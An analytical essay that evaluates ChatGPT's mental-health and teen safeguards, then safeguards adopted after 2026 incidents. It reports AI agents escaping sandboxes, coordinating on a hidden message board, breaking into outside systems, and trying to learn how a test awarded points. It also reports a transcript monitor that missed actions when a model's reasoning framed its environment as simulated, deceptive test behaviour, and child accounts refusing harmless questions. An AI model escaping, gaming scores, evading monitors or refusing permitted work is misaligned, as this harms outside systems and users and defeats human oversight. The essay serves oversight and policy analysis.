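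The 65% figure comes from real use, but OpenAI did not publish the rates behind it. A fall from 2% of responses to 0.7% would be a 65% reduction, and so would a fall from 20% to 7%. If each of the 1.2 million people received one relevant response a week, 8,400 poor responses a week would remain in the first case and 84,000 in the second. The figures also don't show how serious those failures were, since a response that doesn't "fully comply" might leave out a helpline or might help someone plan a suicide.

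Another weakness of the difficult tests is that OpenAI built them around cases its existing models handled badly. Suppose two equally good models each mishandle 10% of conversations, but not the same ones. On a test containing only conversations the older model mishandled, the older model will score close to zero and the newer one about 90%. This selection effect may explain part of OpenAI's most dramatic result, a rise in compliance from 27% to 92% on conversations about psychosis, mania and delusions.

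The clinicians' ratings avoid some of the problems of automated scoring, but two clinicians agreed on whether an answer was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time. If half of the answers were undesirable, two people guessing at random would agree 50% of the time, so the ratings are still informative. OpenAI did not say whether the clinicians knew which model had written each answer. If they did, some may have favoured the new one.

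Without the failure rates, readers also cannot calculate a margin of error for the 52% figure. If each model wrote half of the 630 answers and GPT-4o failed 40% of the time, the true reduction would probably lie between 37% and 63%. If GPT-4o failed only 10% of the time, the range would be 13% to 73%.

OpenAI describes the clinicians who graded its tests as independent, but it recruited them through its own network of physicians. Even so, live traffic, clinicians and automated tests all showed an improvement, so the October model probably gave better answers by OpenAI's standards. All three measured only what the chatbot wrote, and nobody checked what happened to the people who read it.

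### Whether the improvement lasted

OpenAI replaces ChatGPT's default model every few months, and each new model can lose some of the previous one's safety improvements. This makes those improvements less permanent than a tanker's second hull, which stays in place for the life of the ship.

This may have happened within six weeks. In November 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* reported that the new everyday model did slightly worse than the October version on difficult tests of mental health and emotional reliance, though still better than the August version. In a small trial with real users, its responses about self-harm were neither clearly better nor clearly worse. OpenAI cautioned that such trials have wide margins of error because bad responses are rare. The next model, GPT-5.2, scored higher on internal tests of self-harm, emotional reliance and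 mental health, according to Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release*.

Long conversations are particularly relevant to the Raine case. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable on a set of long, difficult conversations. Seven months later, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses had improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. If this means the share of safe responses rose by half, it was at most 67% before the update, since it could not exceed 100% afterward. At least a third of responses would therefore have failed the new test before the update.

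The two tests used different conversations, so their results show how much a score of 95% depends on the choice of test, not that ChatGPT got worse in between. The May update also gave ChatGPT short notes about warning signs in a user's earlier conversations. OpenAI reported a 39% improvement in suicide and self-harm cases that unfolded over several conversations, but again gave no starting rate.

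In August 2026 OpenAI released another default model, although it had done significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the company saw no increase in bad responses when it tried the model with real users, and that it would investigate why the two results differed. The trial with real users is only partly reassuring, because a trial can easily miss a small rise in a rare failure. But the simulated users were deliberately difficult, so the model's worse performance with them may affect few real people.

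The same report included OpenAI's first published tests of how its models treat under-18s, which found no significant difference from the previous models. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) said that GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model, applied limits for under-18s more consistently.

OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing results that made its new models look worse. Doing so also makes its favourable results a little more believable, since a company that wanted only good publicity could have left the unfavourable ones out.

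### How outsiders rated the answers

One outside test contradicted OpenAI's account. In October 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported giving GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same 120 prompts on subjects such as suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 63 of them and GPT-4o to 52. If the two models were equally safe, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six.

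OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect its October update, and that the group had used GPT-5 through the API, the connection for software developers, which lacks some of ChatGPT's safeguards. Both objections are fair. The test is evidence that GPT-5 was not clearly safer at launch, but it can't show whether the later changes worked.

Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, came closer to OpenAI's conclusion. They ran 14 scripted conversations five times on each of three OpenAI models and scored the 2,100 responses from 1 to 10. A clinical psychologist designed the scripts, which included a suicidal user and a minor who self-harmed.

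| Average score out of 10 | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |

Some large differences don't show in the averages. The newer model, GPT-5-mini, detected danger sooner. When the minor began to disclose self-harm, GPT-4o scored only 3.6 for detecting the crisis, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8. But in a conversation about panic attacks, GPT-5-mini was more likely to give advice that a professional should handle. It scored 7.64 for avoiding unsafe advice, compared with 9.68 for GPT-4o.

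The researchers used their own automated scoring system, and a different one might have classified some responses differently. Repeating a script five times doesn't produce five independent scenarios, so the results depend heavily on the 14 they chose. They also tested through the API, and GPT-5-mini is a small model, not the one OpenAI updated in October. The study supports the claim that newer OpenAI models detect crises better, but it doesn't test the October update.

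The largest of these outside tests, *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, November 2026), simulated 32,555 conversations between chatbots and teenagers aged 13 to 17. Twelve clinicians helped design the study and wrote or reviewed 106 scenarios. The researchers then varied how the teenager behaved, so that one version might accept an offer of help and another refuse it. They tested 18 chatbots against 22 safety criteria, such as responding properly to signs of suicide risk and not encouraging emotional dependence.

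On average the chatbots failed 43.3% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had the lowest failure rate, 14.0%, and the worst chatbot failed 62.4% of the time. These rates look high partly because of how the researchers counted. A chatbot failed a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any version of that scenario, and there were about nine versions of each. A chatbot that failed just 2% of versions, independently of one another, would get a failure rate of about 17%:

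1 − 0.98⁹ ≈ 0.17

The researchers also repeated the conversations after telling the chatbots that the user was a teenager and that they should put safety first. They based this instruction partly on OpenAI's own principles for under-18s. The average failure rate fell to 24.9%. Failures on emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, but failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%. These are averages for all 18 chatbots, so OpenAI's model may have done much better. Still, they suggest that it is easier to stop a chatbot from acting like a romantic partner than to get it to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk.

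No real teenagers took part, and the researchers didn't test ChatGPT for Teens, which has extra safeguards. Software did the scoring, and it matched the majority of clinicians on 91% of judgements, but most of those were about whether a criterion applied. Agreement was only moderate on the smaller set of judgements about the quality of a response.

### Whether an alert reaches a parent in time

Even if ChatGPT responds well, a parent may need to know that a child is in danger. In October 2025, less than four weeks after the parental controls launched, Common Sense Media (2025) gave ChatGPT a "High Risk" rating for teenagers. Its testers found that alerts about suicide or self-harm often took more than 24 hours to arrive, and that ChatGPT's safeguards worked well in short exchanges but weakened in long ones.

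Zhu also found that enforcement was delayed when testing a simulated teenage account for the Family Online Safety Institute, a non-profit (*Testing OpenAI Parental Controls*). Part of the delay may be because OpenAI has people review each case. The review should reduce false alarms, but a teenager in immediate danger can't wait a day. When OpenAI launched Trusted Contact in May 2026, it said it aimed to review its safety notifications in under an hour. It has not published how often it meets that target.

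Common Sense Media advised OpenAI on the parental controls, and the launch announcement quoted a Common Sense director, Robbie Torney, calling them "a good starting point". Three months after giving its "High Risk" rating, the group joined OpenAI in proposing a child-safety law. These ties make it less likely that hostility to the company explains the bad rating. But the group's published summary doesn't give the number of alerts tested, so "often" could mean three out of four or 30 out of 40.

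In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*, Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026) linked a child's account to a parent's email address and tried seven kinds of risky conversation. The parent received no alerts about privacy violations, fraud, hate speech or malware. Alerts about physical harm, pornography and health questions arrived only some of the time.

The lack of alerts in those four categories isn't necessarily a fault, because at launch OpenAI had promised alerts about possible self-harm, not about malware. The researchers' finding that alerts about physical harm were intermittent is more worrying, although that category may include conversations that were never meant to trigger an alert. An AI model wrote the first drafts of the test messages, and the researchers did not check them against the way real children write. They also monitored only email, although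 OpenAI also sends alerts by text message and phone notification. They found that the current version of ChatGPT gave fewer inappropriate answers than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

The number of families who receive alerts is unknown. Nearly a third of American teenagers use AI chatbots every day, and ChatGPT is the most popular, according to a Pew Research Center survey cited by NBC Palm Springs (2026). In February 2026 OpenAI reported "encouraging engagement from families" with the parental controls but gave no numbers. If enrolment were as low as the 2% that Snap reported for its family controls, and crises were equally common among enrolled and unenrolled teenagers, even a perfect alert system would notify families of only 2% of crises.

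In August, Torney and Radesky asked OpenAI for this number in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*. They also asked how quickly alerts arrive and how often the system fails to send one. Common Sense Media had previously rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for mental health support but had not yet tested the new version.

### Who gets the teenage version

The default protections apply without any action by parents, but they depend on identifying which users are teenagers. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) explains that software estimates a user's age from signs such as the hours they are active, how long the account has existed and the age they gave. When the estimate is uncertain, the software applies the teenage restrictions.

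The system classed minors as adults about 12% of the time, according to The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, that would leave about 12 million young people without the protections. The 12% figure dates from early in the rollout, and OpenAI may have improved the system since. The system also can't cover teenagers who use ChatGPT without logging in.

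Age prediction also had a commercial purpose. OpenAI was planning an "Adult Mode" that would allow erotic conversations, and it needed a way to keep children out. The Decoder reports that the company's wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed the plan in January 2026 and that OpenAI later postponed it indefinitely. Adult Mode would have made the same error rate more harmful, because a 15-year-old whom the software mistook for an adult could have gained access to erotic conversations.

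### New harms and harm that moves

TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some adults were stuck in the teenage version. They can get out by sending a selfie to Persona, the identity firm that Character.AI also used, but some see that as an invasion of privacy. OpenAI could reduce this problem by making the age filter more lenient, but more children would then pass as adults.

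Children also lose access to useful answers. Ersoz and colleagues found that, on the child's account, ChatGPT often refused harmless questions about anatomy homework, historical texts that quoted slurs, and how to avoid being hacked. It didn't tell parents about these refusals. A child who can't get an answer about anatomy may ask a different chatbot.

Alerts could also discourage teenagers from asking for help. Mock and colleagues note that adolescents often fear that confiding in a professional will lead to a call to their parents. Some may have the same fear about ChatGPT and hide their distress, log out or use another product. No one appears to have measured how many do.

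As with OxyContin, the effect of a safeguard depends partly on how dangerous the substitute is. On the *SAFE-Teen* test, the worst chatbot failed more than four times as often as OpenAI's model. Suppose a safeguard cuts ChatGPT's failure rate from 30% to 14%, but 20 of every 100 teenagers switch to the worst chatbot in response. The number who meet a failure would fall from 30 to about 24 instead of 14, so these switches would cancel more than half of the benefit. The 30% and the 20 are invented, and failing a test is not the same as harming someone.

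Replacing a model can itself cause distress. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o, thousands of users protested, and some described losing a companion. Many said the newer models lacked empathy, but Keeman and Keeman found almost no difference in empathy scores. They suggest that users noticed a change in how the models handled risk. Some of the protesters may have been among the users most dependent on ChatGPT, so a change meant to protect them could have hurt them in the short term.

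### The demand for proof

Steven Adler, who used to lead product safety at OpenAI, argued in the New York Times in October 2025 that the company should prove it had dealt with its mental health problems, because people deserved more than its word. He welcomed the figures on users in distress but objected that OpenAI had published none for earlier months, so nobody could see a trend. He wanted it to report regularly, as some social media companies do.

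A week after OpenAI released its October figures, Georgetown Law (2025) published a similar critique by three former officials of American consumer protection agencies. They complained that OpenAI had chosen its own measures, had not explained why it left out problems such as substance abuse, and had not committed to updating the numbers. They also asked how independent the clinicians were and whether their advice could prevail when it conflicted with profit.

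Some of these complaints are weaker now. OpenAI promised to add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests, and it has reported results for several later models. But it has kept changing the tests, and it warns that scores from different reports often can't be compared. It doesn't appear to have repeated its estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning.

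A regular estimate would be useful, but it wouldn't provide the proof Adler wants, because a change in the 0.15% figure wouldn't by itself show whether the safeguards prevented suicides. The figure could rise because ChatGPT attracted more people in distress, or fall because users learned to hide their distress.

OpenAI says that its work is unfinished and that imperfect safeguards are better than none. It accepts that its parental alerts will sometimes raise a false alarm and prefers that to staying silent. OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (August 2026) acknowledges that families, schools and clinicians need clearer evidence. The company has a reasonable case for launching safeguards before that evidence exists, since a teenager in crisis can't wait for a long study, but this doesn't justify leaving the results unmeasured a year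 later.

### A verdict for each link

The safeguards have to be judged separately, because better answers reach nearly everyone who uses ChatGPT while alerts reach only those who enrol.

| Link in the chain | Better answers from the chatbot | Alerts to parents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The safeguard exists | **Supported.** OpenAI has released the updates | **Supported.** Testers have received alerts |
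| 2. It works as described | **Supported**, with setbacks. OpenAI's tests and one outside study found improvement, but some later models did worse | **Contradicted** in October 2025, when alerts often came a day late. **Unknown** since OpenAI set its one-hour target |
| 3. It reaches the people at risk | **Supported** for the general updates, which are on by default. The teenage protections missed about 12% of minors in early 2026 | **Unknown.** OpenAI has not said how many families have linked accounts |
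| 4. It prevents the harmful event | **Unknown.** No one has published data on what users did next | **Unknown.** No one has published how often parents acted in time |
| 5. It lowers total harm | **Unknown.** Refusals, unsafe advice and moves to other chatbots could cancel some of the benefit | **Unknown.** Some teenagers may avoid confiding in ChatGPT |

On this evidence, the better answers are more likely than the alerts to be a substantive safeguard, but neither has earned that label yet.

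OpenAI could fill in the third row today by publishing the number of linked accounts. The fourth and fifth rows require a study of users rather than of the models' responses. OpenAI is better placed than most to run one because it already compares new models in live trials, though it measures only what the models write. With users' consent, researchers could also compare hospital records between the groups using each model. More than a million users a week show signs of planning suicide, so there might be enough serious injuries for a comparison.

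## Safeguards added after AI agents broke into outside systems

Researchers could in principle count injuries among ChatGPT's users, but counting doesn't work for a very large harm that may happen only once or never. An AI agent, a model that works through a long task without a person directing each step, could one day cause such a disaster.

Suppose the chance of such a disaster is 1% a year and a new safeguard halves it. By the rough formula for before-and-after comparisons, detecting that drop would require about 50 disasters before the safeguard was added, which would take about 5,000 years. A decade without a disaster would be almost no evidence that the safeguard worked, because the chance of such a decade is about 90% without the safeguard and 95% with it. Evaluators therefore have to rely on the causes of smaller failures, tests, and counts of near misses.

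### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It ran the models as agents in sandboxes, isolated computing environments meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents found a way to exchange messages, got online and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They also got into part of OpenAI's research network. OpenAI detected the activity on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

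About 1,200 agents used an improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test awarded points. They gained no points, because OpenAI's scoring was simpler than they had assumed.

OpenAI's technical report describes earlier warnings. In late May, one of the company's teams saw agents posting messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to similar activity, but those on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. After the agents crashed a shared service on 4 July, engineers blocked the routes they had found. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were online again by the next day.

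That first repair closed particular routes but did not remove the agents' reason for looking for them. The test's 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. Before the suit, OpenAI had called the break-in a "warning shot" for the company and the world. It also says that the guardrails on its released products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. OpenAI's technical report could help either side because it states that staff had seen the warning signs, but that the leaders responsible for responding had not understood what the message board meant.

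OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, a rival developer, to search its own records. It found three break-ins in July and a fourth in August. All four happened in security tests that the same outside contractor had built. Anthropic had told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but the contractor's environment had an open connection.

In the most serious case, the model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Another model attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. Anthropic initially described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures. By September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they pursued their tasks recklessly and explained away signs that the systems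 were real. It found no attempt to hide evidence.

### What METR could and could not see

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They examined about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files, and spoke with nine researchers in some depth. OpenAI twice invited them back to fill gaps in the data. METR took no fee but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

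OpenAI limited METR's investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded the first message boards in May and the later break-in to OpenAI's own network. The agreed scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its planned fixes. METR could not run the main model involved, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, and could not search the company's systems directly. METR's report is good evidence about what the agents did, but it doesn't show whether the later safeguards work.

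METR was more independent of OpenAI financially than in what it could publish. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the broad scope and terms of the work. METR said that, apart from removals noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also acknowledged that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators had affected some judgement calls in drafting, but it stood by its findings.

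Because there was so much material, the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, although that model had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out.

According to The Decoder, METR had argued that a full investigation should assess whether a developer's planned fixes address the root causes, and that such an investigation could take weeks or months. METR's agreement with Anthropic comes closer to this because it runs for an initial eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the incident dates, and lets employees share confidential information.

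### What the companies changed

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, groups the company's safeguards by stage, from sandboxes during research to monitoring after release. OpenAI describes its main changes in its August technical report and later posts. Anthropic describes its changes in its September assessment and in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Alignment here means how far a model behaves as its developer intends.

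| Change | Harm it addresses | Can an outsider check it? | What would show failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI:** offline environments and stronger sandboxes | Agents reaching outside systems | Not without access to its network | An agent gets online from an environment that should be offline |
| **OpenAI:** more monitoring of agents' written reasoning | Attacks that continue unnoticed for days | Not without the logs | A victim notices an attack before OpenAI does |
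| **OpenAI:** Control Room, a central system for stopping agents | Agents that keep running after an alert | Only if incident reports give exact times | Agents keep working after staff decide to stop them |
| **OpenAI:** stricter alignment training and testing | Agents' willingness to break rules | Partly, by testing released models | New models break rules as often as old ones on the same test |
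| **OpenAI:** a central incident-response process | Warnings that don't reach the people in charge | Rarely, unless OpenAI discloses the warnings | Staff see a serious warning and the test continues |
| **Anthropic:** software that blocks escape attempts as they happen | Agents leaving a sandbox | Not without access to its systems | An agent escapes and the run continues |
| **Anthropic:** rules for outside testers on isolation, clear limits and solvable tasks | Mistakes such as the open connection | The testers can, but the public can't | An agent in a tester's environment attacks a real system |
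| **Anthropic:** new alignment tests and more training on when to stop | Recklessness and biased reasoning | Partly, by testing released models | A model passes the tests and later attacks a real system |
| **Anthropic:** automated review of most internal agent activity | Incidents that nobody noticed | Not without the logs | Someone else finds an incident that the review missed |

Most of these changes match a known cause. For example, Anthropic's rule that testers should confirm a task is solvable addresses the impossible tasks that led OpenAI's agents to look for a way out. But outsiders can check very little of this because they can't see inside a sandbox on a company's research network.

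The companies' own tests gave mixed results. Anthropic recreated a security exercise in which the only solution lay outside the permitted area. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% and 33% for two newer models. The newer models had only returned to the usual range after one unusually bad model, since the five others in the comparison scored between 12% and 39%. A second test, which measured attempts to escape a sandbox, gives better evidence of progress. The newest model made no attempts, while the six older ones tried to escape in 26% to 70% of runs.

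Even that result can't be credited wholly to the fixes. Anthropic suspects that changes to its training, some of which it had begun in the spring, explain the improvement. The result also comes from simulations, in which the newer models took severely harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were fake.

According to Anthropic's assessment, the company trained a version of Mythos 5 with exercises that taught the model to accept failure, but chose a version without them, partly because employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic now calls removing the exercises a mistake.

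Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the break-ins. The new blocking software caught them reliably. But an existing monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. OpenAI's expanded monitoring could have the same weakness if it relies too much on what agents write about their own actions.

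OpenAI had its strongest models attack its new sandboxes. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published in October, lists three kinds of weakness the models found: escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. Finding these weaknesses in a supervised exercise is better than finding them in an attack, but the exercise can't show how many remain.

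### The September failure

The new safeguards had an unplanned test on 20 September, when an agent got through a gap in a training sandbox's network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) gives the times from OpenAI's incident report. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent first got a question through, and someone at OpenAI responded within another three. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

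The sandbox and the automatic stop failed, but the monitoring worked. Detection was much faster than in July, when agents were active for days before OpenAI understood what was happening. However, one agent questioning a chatbot may be easier to spot than hundreds of agents using a shared service, so the two times aren't a fair before-and-after comparison.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. That figure leaves out the time needed to notice a problem and decide. With a 35-second stop, the September agent would still have been online for at least 12 minutes, and for much longer if staff had hesitated. The company could make the figure more useful by publishing the total time from an agent's first forbidden action to its last.

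### Near misses at nuclear plants

The September failure was a precursor event, like a Waymo car illegally passing a school bus. Nuclear engineers have studied precursor events for decades.

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and operators, misreading the situation, cut back the emergency cooling water. Eighteen months earlier, a valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and operators had made a similar mistake. That reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage, and the lesson never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

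By the end of 1979 American utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to share such lessons and inspect one another. About every two years, its teams, which include staff from other utilities, spend a week or two at each plant, watching people work and grading the plant. The inspection reports are confidential, but the institute tells the industry's chief executives how the plants compare, and a poor grade can raise a utility's insurance costs.

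The industry also counted unplanned automatic shutdowns, which happen when a reactor's safety system detects a problem and stops the reactor. A shutdown means that a safeguard worked and is not itself an accident, but it also means that something went wrong, and it gives other equipment a chance to fail. A typical American reactor had about seven a year in 1980 and around one by the mid-1990s. The industry's total fell from roughly 500 a year to about 100, a drop far too large to be chance.

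Every American nuclear utility joined the institute, so no comparison group exists, and several other things could explain the fall:

- The federal regulator imposed many new requirements after the accident and stationed inspectors at every plant.
- New reactors tend to shut down more often in their first years, and many of those that opened in the 1980s had settled down by the 1990s.
- Each day offline cost a utility a great deal of money, so it had a commercial reason to prevent shutdowns.
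- Utilities adjusted some safety systems so that harmless fluctuations no longer triggered them.

In his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, the political scientist Joseph Rees credited the institute with a real improvement but thought that improvement depended on the regulator. The institute had criticised management at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. The regulator shut the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had slept on duty. A scathing letter from the institute helped force out the utility's leaders only after the shutdown.

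Counts can also look good while a serious danger goes unmeasured. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football into the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the coolant. The plant's official performance indicators had been satisfactory, but none of them measured corrosion of the lid.

In its policy plans, OpenAI proposes something similar to the nuclear institute, in which it would develop safety standards with other leading developers "with or without government support". The Peach Bottom case and the chemical industry's experience with Responsible Care are reasons to doubt that this would work without government support. Unlike AI companies, most nuclear utilities also had a local monopoly, so they could share their failures without losing customers to one another.

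### Counting near misses by AI agents

An AI equivalent to unplanned shutdowns would have to be an event that is frequent, clearly defined and can lead to serious harm. Several kinds of event might qualify, but a company could manipulate the count of each.

| Possible count | What it would measure | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to leave a sandbox, per million hours of agent work | Willingness to break limits | Add many hours of easy work to the total |
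| Successful escapes | Strength of the sandbox | Call an escape a configuration error and leave it out |
| Time from first forbidden action to alert, and from alert to stop | Speed of monitoring and response | Report only the time after a decision to stop |
| Serious alerts that staff dismissed | Whether people act on warnings | Classify fewer alerts as serious |
| Incidents that outsiders found first | Gaps in monitoring | Settle quietly with the victims |

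The first row matters most because the choice of total can greatly change a rate. Anthropic's July search found three incidents in 141,006 test runs, or one in 47,000. Its later search covered about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found four, or one in 120 million. Anthropic had a good reason to widen the search, which was to find incidents it had missed, but a company that wanted to look safer would choose the lower rate.

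Better monitoring detects more near misses, so a company that reports them honestly may report more just after it improves its safeguards. A regulator that punished every increase would encourage companies to monitor less carefully.

Training can also distort the count. If a developer trains a model to avoid triggering its monitor, the model may learn to hide its attempts. Anthropic says it modified the blocking software in its training environments to avoid rewarding evasion. An outside team could check for hidden attempts by reviewing a random sample of runs that the monitor did not flag, much as engineers in Gujarat repeated auditors' readings.

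Near misses also differ in importance. Since 1979 the American nuclear regulator has estimated, for the more serious events, the chance that each would have led to damage to the reactor's core. The same could be done crudely for AI agents. In an invented example, a company has 1,000 minor escape attempts in a year, each with a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a disaster, and one long break-in with a one-in-100 chance:

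(1,000 × 0.000001) + (1 × 0.01) = 0.011

If the company halves the minor attempts, its raw count falls by half, but its estimated risk falls by less than 5%. The probabilities behind that estimate are hard to determine. Nuclear engineers know which pumps and valves must fail before a core melts, but nobody has a comparable model of how an escaped agent would cause a catastrophe. The chance that an escape leads to catastrophe may also grow as models become more capable, so risk might not fall even if the number of escapes does.

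### Delayed models as evidence

Both companies also gave up time. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the July break-in, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). In August, its largest planned training run was still on hold, according to a statement carried by Virtualization Review (2026). The new monitoring needs about 20% more computing power, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The delays and extra computing suggest that OpenAI wanted more than good publicity, though they can't show that the measures work.

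In late September OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent, and OpenAI needed to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had also been more deceptive in tests.

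On the favourable reading, the safety test served its purpose, because a bad result led OpenAI to change an expensive decision. TikTok, by contrast, did not change its time limit after a test showed that it barely reduced use. OpenAI was also holding the model back for a relevant fault, since persistence was one of the causes of the July break-in.

On the sceptical reading, OpenAI gave up less by delaying than it seemed to. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the company was already short of computing power and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had been released by November. OpenAI could help outsiders choose between these readings by publishing both models' scores on the same alignment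 tests, along with the pass mark it had set in advance.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed the first phase of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision, although it came four months after Anthropic disclosed its first break-ins.

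The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research in the meantime. A sceptic could fairly say that the delay brought six weeks of headlines but barely postponed the danger.

But the estimate measures only how much later the danger arrives, and comes from a model of AI progress rather than from observation. Amodei's stated aim was to be better prepared for that danger. The delay could help far more than three extra days would if Anthropic uses the six weeks to fix a weakness that would have let an agent escape, but it will achieve very little if training resumes in January with the same weaknesses. Earlier in 2026, when Anthropic moved staff from other projects to security work, it set strict criteria that each team had to meet before returning.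 Publishing similar criteria for the training delay, and letting an outsider confirm that the company had met them, would show whether Anthropic had used the time to fix such weaknesses.
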